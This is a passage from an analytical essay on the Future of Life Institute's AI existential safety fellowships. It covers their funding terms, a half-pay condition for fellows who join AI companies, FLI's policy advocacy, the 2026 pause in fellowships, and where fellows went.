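This is the size of a large project grant from 2018, when the average was about $200,000 and Dorsa Sadigh received $250,000. If FLI had spent all $25 million on PhD students, it could have supported at most a hundred, and fewer after paying their tuition.

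FLI could therefore fund either a defined project by an established team or one PhD student for five years, for about the same money. The project is the safer choice if the aim is a result in the next few years, because a student may change subject or leave research altogether. The case for funding the student depends on their later career, since a good one may work on the problem for decades and supervise others.

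The weak point is time, since a student who started in autumn 2022 would normally finish in 2027 and would be unlikely to have PhD students of their own before about 2030. Tegmark said in the podcast that most AI researchers expected AI to match the human mind within decades. On that schedule, two or three generations of students could still contribute. If reaching that point took ten years, most of the benefit would have to come from the fellows' own PhD work, and a project grant to someone who already knew the field would look better. The postdoctoral fellowship partly addresses this, since a postdoc may be only a few years from a faculty job.

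It is also doubtful that FLI was filling much of a gap, since Open Philanthropy was already paying for PhD students. On 15 October 2021 its staff member Asya Bergal advertised a similar scheme to a mailing list for women in machine learning. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) lists up to five years of support with a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for expenses. Applications were due on 29 October and letters of recommendation on 5 November. All these terms match FLI's. The two funders may have coordinated, as FLI's grants manager, Andrea Berman, said in the podcast that she had been talking to other funders about working together, but neither funder mentions an agreement on terms.

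The schemes differed in scope. Open Philanthropy wanted students interested in the large-scale, long-term effects of AI, and welcomed those who already had funding. FLI asked for research on existential safety specifically, and wanted existing students only if they could not otherwise afford to do this research. A strong candidate could reasonably have applied to both. FLI's most distinctive contributions were the postdoctoral fellowship and the list of supervisors.

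### Whether the Community grew out of the earlier rounds

There was some continuity between FLI's earlier work and the Community. Tegmark was president of FLI throughout. Russell, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, was among the first professors listed, and by April 2024 the list also included José Hernández-Orallo and The Anh Han, who had both won grants in 2018. On the application page, FLI asks whether researchers want to ensure that AGI, "if ever developed", is safe and beneficial, which was also the theme of the 2018 round. As in 2018, FLI also took other funders' money as a reason to do something else.

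However, none of the ten grantees from 2018 is among the nine professors whose profiles date from September 2021, and only two of the ten had joined by April 2024. If FLI had started from its list of grantees, more of them should be among the members. Tegmark and Filan did not mention the earlier rounds when explaining the programme. The June announcement mentions past grants only to clarify that FLI would again pay in dollars, not cryptocurrency.

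The donor and at least some of the staff were new. Berman's page on FLI's site dates from 23 August 2021, and she said in the podcast that she had learned a lot about existential risk "in the last couple of months". FLI's tax returns list no spending on salaries before 2021, although it may have paid people as contractors. FLI also changed how it recruited researchers. In 2015 and 2018 it chose among proposals and published the winners' names once, when the competition ended. The Community has no final round, and a professor can join without proposing a project or receiving money.

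## Policy, independence from AI companies, and how the Community has fared

While FLI was collecting its first applications to the Community, it was also trying to influence policy. The newsletter in which Gilgallon announced the fellowships has a longer section on this work. In Brussels, FLI wanted the European Union's planned AI Act to ban all manipulation by AI and to class large language models such as GPT-3 as high-risk, so that developers would have to screen them for safety and security flaws before selling them. In the US, it was advising the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a framework for managing AI risk, and asked it to account for unlikely but very large harms. In Geneva, two FLI staff members told a United Nations meeting that people who work on AI opposed autonomous weapons that target humans.

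### The case for rules and for independent researchers

A safety technique only reduces risk if the companies building AI use it. Suppose researchers found a reliable test for deception that added six months to the development of every new model. A company could avoid falling behind its rivals by skipping the test, and most of the extra danger would fall on everyone else. Better research might shorten the delay, but any remaining delay would give some company a reason to skip the test unless a law required all of them to use it.

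In its position on AI, FLI calls regulation "the only mechanism" that can deliver the necessary transparency, oversight and safeguards. It also criticises "responsible scaling", in which companies promise to pause if their models become too dangerous. Companies make these promises voluntarily, would have to keep them despite intense competitive pressure, and would pause only once the danger was apparent.

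Anthony Aguirre, now FLI's executive director, described the alternative in an interview published in February 2025 with Filan, who had helped to launch the fellowships in 2021. Aguirre wanted governments to license the most advanced AI systems, with stricter requirements for more powerful ones and none for very lightweight or narrow ones. Companies already test their models before release, he said, but it is unclear what would happen if they found something dangerous. Under a licensing system, a disinterested third party would carry out the tests or check them, and the company could not release the model without approval. He pointed out that aircraft, cars and drugs already go through a similar process.

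FLI wants a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aguirre compared controlling such a system to ten kindergartners bringing in a corporate chief executive to help them. The children have no way of controlling someone who knows more than they do and is more persuasive. He said that nobody knows whether the problem can be solved, and that companies should not go ahead on the assumption that someone will solve it in time.

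Researchers still have plenty to do, because a licensing office cannot demand proof of safety unless someone knows what a proof would look like, and Aguirre said that nobody can yet give such guarantees for superintelligence. FLI also calls for far greater investment in technical safety, and counts the Community and the Buterin fellows among its contributions. Another reason to fund academics is the need for disinterested checkers. If almost everyone who understands advanced models works for the companies that make them, a government has few other people to ask. FLI does not make this last argument explicitly, but it follows from what Aguirre proposed.

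Money makes the problem worse because AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who argues for delaying a product by a year may be arguing against their own financial interest. FLI also needs people without that stake for its own work, because it publishes an index that grades the companies on safety. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible.

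Aguirre said FLI began as a "more academic group" that also brought people together. In its early days it could get the heads of the AI labs into one room, smiling and agreeing with each other. By 2025 some of them were bitter rivals, and FLI was doing far more policy work. He dated FLI's stronger advocacy to the 2023 pause letter, which opposed the big companies' aims more directly than FLI's campaigns on weapons had.

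FLI counts the AI Act as a success and says it pushed for the law to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The law now covers them, but FLI's influence on that outcome is hard to establish because many other groups were lobbying on the same law.

### The half-pay condition

FLI says it offers the Buterin Fellowships to build a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". New fellows must now confirm that they know FLI's view of moving from the fellowship to a company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI considers such a move "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team.

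A fellow who takes such a job within two years of finishing agrees to donate half of their gross pay every month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and FLI approve. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies this applies to.

FLI does not say when it introduced the condition. It appears on the page for the PhD round that closed on 21 November 2025 and in FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* for the round that closed on 5 January 2026. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships* summarises the funding and eligibility terms of the autumn 2023 call but mentions no restriction on later jobs. FLI therefore probably added the condition in 2024 or 2025, although the short summary could have left it out.

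A fellow who paid 40% of their gross pay in tax, in a country that gave no tax relief for donations, would keep only a tenth of that pay after donating. The US and the UK do give relief, so most fellows would keep more. The two-year period determines which jobs count, but FLI sets no date after which a fellow in such a job could stop donating.

The condition would probably deter people from taking these jobs more than it would remove the conflict of interest. A fellow who keeps half of their shares still gains when the price rises, and the other half goes to a charity they helped choose. *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, FLI's page for a scheme it launched in 2024, includes no such condition, although policy researchers can have conflicts of interest as easily as technical researchers can. The condition also doesn't apply to ordinary members of the Community, such as Alex Turner,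 who works at Google DeepMind.

There are good arguments against it. Much of the work of making advanced models safe happens inside the companies, with models that outsiders cannot fully examine, and someone has to do it. An employee may also be more persuasive than an outside critic. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person imagined a colleague arguing for caution by pointing out that it would hurt everyone's shares, including their own. Another commenter had already made a legally binding pledge to give half to charity, so the size of FLI's demand is not unheard of, but that person made the pledge voluntarily.

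FLI's August 2026 newsletter also mentions that more than 1,000 AI company employees had asked for a slowdown option, which shows that people paid by these companies do sometimes speak out. FLI could reply that asking for the option to slow down is very different from getting a company to do it.

The condition may also put off students who do not yet know where they want to work. A 22-year-old starting a PhD would have to make a promise about a job they might take at 29, and other funders may not ask for that. FLI could answer that a fellowship costs it a quarter of a million dollars before tuition, and that it has no duty to train staff for companies it considers dangerous. That answer is fair for students who already plan to join such a company, but weaker for undecided students, whose careers a fellowship might influence most.

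Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder and board member, was an early investor in Anthropic and has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. A fellow could reasonably ask why the rule is stricter for a new graduate than for a board member, though Tallinn's investment doesn't make FLI wrong about conflicts of interest.

### What Buterin has said

Vitalik Buterin, for whom the fellowships are named, has joined the debate about whether safety researchers should work for AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), the debate began with a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which urges employees who think their work on advanced AI is dangerous to resign and say so publicly. The blogger Scott Alexander argued instead for keeping safety-minded researchers at the leading labs and helping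 those labs compete.

Buterin replied in an essay reported on 5 December 2026. He criticised a plan in which a supposedly safe company gains a decisive lead, stops its rivals worldwide, solves alignment in private and then shares the benefits. He doubted that the company's safety commitments would survive the competition. If several labs followed the same plan, each could see the others as a threat, leading to an arms race.

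This is close to FLI's distrust of the companies, but Buterin proposes a different remedy. He wants developers to release models publicly, combined with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. FLI also wants international oversight, but government licensing is of limited use once anyone can download the model. EconoTimes reports no comment on FLI in the essay. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report of a separate statement in which Buterin supported some of FLI's recent moves but expressed concern about its shift towards large-scale political action. He cannot reverse that shift, because his gift had no conditions.

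### The pause in fellowships

By August 2026 FLI had announced that it would take no applications that autumn while it paused "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction". According to FLI's *Fellowships* overview page, the pause covers all three schemes: the technical PhD, the postdoc and US-China governance. FLI has no timeline for a decision and advises applicants to plan accordingly. It praises the fellows' work and does not say what it thinks needs to change. The length of a PhD may be one reason, since a student who started in autumn 2027 would normally finish in 2032, but this is speculation.

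The pause removes the main benefit the Community offered professors. In November 2026, FLI was still inviting applications from professors interested in "free funding" for graduate students or postdocs, although nobody could apply for a new fellowship. FLI's *Grantmaking work* lists meetings, an online community and the chance to apply for travel support as the remaining benefits for members. Students with other funding can still use the directory to find a supervisor.

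The fellowships had not returned by early December. FLI's newsletter headlines over the preceding year are mostly about legislation, lawsuits and public campaigns, and none mentions the fellowships. The recent projects on FLI's home page are the Pro-Human Assembly, a declaration on AI, a campaign called Protect What's Human, and the AI Safety Index.

### Whether the list brought people in

FLI listed 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 64 by November 2026. The list may have attracted professors to the subject, but the increase could also have come from professors who already cared about it gradually hearing about the list, or from growth in the whole field. All 34 people from 2024 are still listed, so members seem to stay on by default, and one cannot tell from the total how many have lost interest or would still take a student.

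To tell these explanations apart, FLI would need to know when each professor joined and compare what they published before and after with the work of similar professors who never joined. It could also ask students how they found their supervisors, but it has published none of this information.

The best outside assessment is the Effective Altruism Forum post whose author met Victor Veitch through FLI. The author thought that the list made AI safety more respectable, by showing that academics considered the problem important and tractable. The author also thought that it made the route into the field clearer and helped researchers who live far from the main centres. The author was hardly neutral, but had seen some of the applications. Most of those were outstanding, and most came from "just a handful of universities".

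The author concluded that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards. That may be right, but it also suggests that the fellowships mainly reached students who were already at universities with AI safety groups. Of the 17 PhD fellows FLI lists, six are at Berkeley and three at Oxford, which both had well-known groups before 2021. Filan had been most excited about newcomers who found the field through FLI's website. Readers cannot tell how many such newcomers there were unless FLI publishes where its applicants came from and whether they had worked on safety before.

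| Class | Technical PhD | Technical postdoc | US-China governance PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 |

These figures come from FLI's pages in October and November 2026, and they can change. In August, FLI listed the PhD fellow Yawen Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023, but by October it listed him at Oxford in the class of 2026.

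Nearly half of the PhD fellows were in the first class, and the later classes were small. A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since funding seventeen students for five years with the full stipend and research allowance would cost $4.25 million before tuition, about a sixth of the $25 million programme. The forum reviewer's experience suggests that good applicants were not scarce, at least in the year of that review. Strong candidates may have turned FLI down for other funders or jobs in industry, or FLI may have chosen to make fewer offers. Yearly counts of offers and refusals would distinguish between these explanations.

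### Where the fellows went

Zhijing Jin came closest to what Tegmark had hoped for in 2021. She was in the first class of fellows, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and is listed in the Community's directory as a possible supervisor for future students. FLI lists eleven papers under her lab's name. One is about whether a group of AI agents can learn to cooperate or will end up acting selfishly, which is close to Critch's worry about many systems causing a disaster together. Another, on how content moderation differs between countries, less obviously fits FLI's definition.

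Jin became a professor in less than the five years the fellowship covers, so she had probably already started her PhD when FLI chose her. FLI may have helped her work on safety, or it may have picked someone who would have succeeded at it anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out would help show which, since the two groups should have been similar at the start.

FLI says its fellows have gone on to join "leading institutions", but apart from Jin's post it does not say where any of the PhD fellows went. It lists papers by five of them. Three from the first class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, co-wrote a paper on the limits of training AI on human feedback, the usual way of making chatbots helpful. For the postdocs, FLI writes that there are "no results to show yet".

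A list of each fellow's first job would show how many had joined the companies FLI names, and so how large a problem the half-pay condition was meant to solve. The condition's effect on careers will take longer to see, because the class of 2026 is the first that clearly entered under it, and a fellow who takes five years to finish would be bound by it until 2033. FLI could already check whether the condition deters applicants by comparing the number and quality of applications before and after introducing it.
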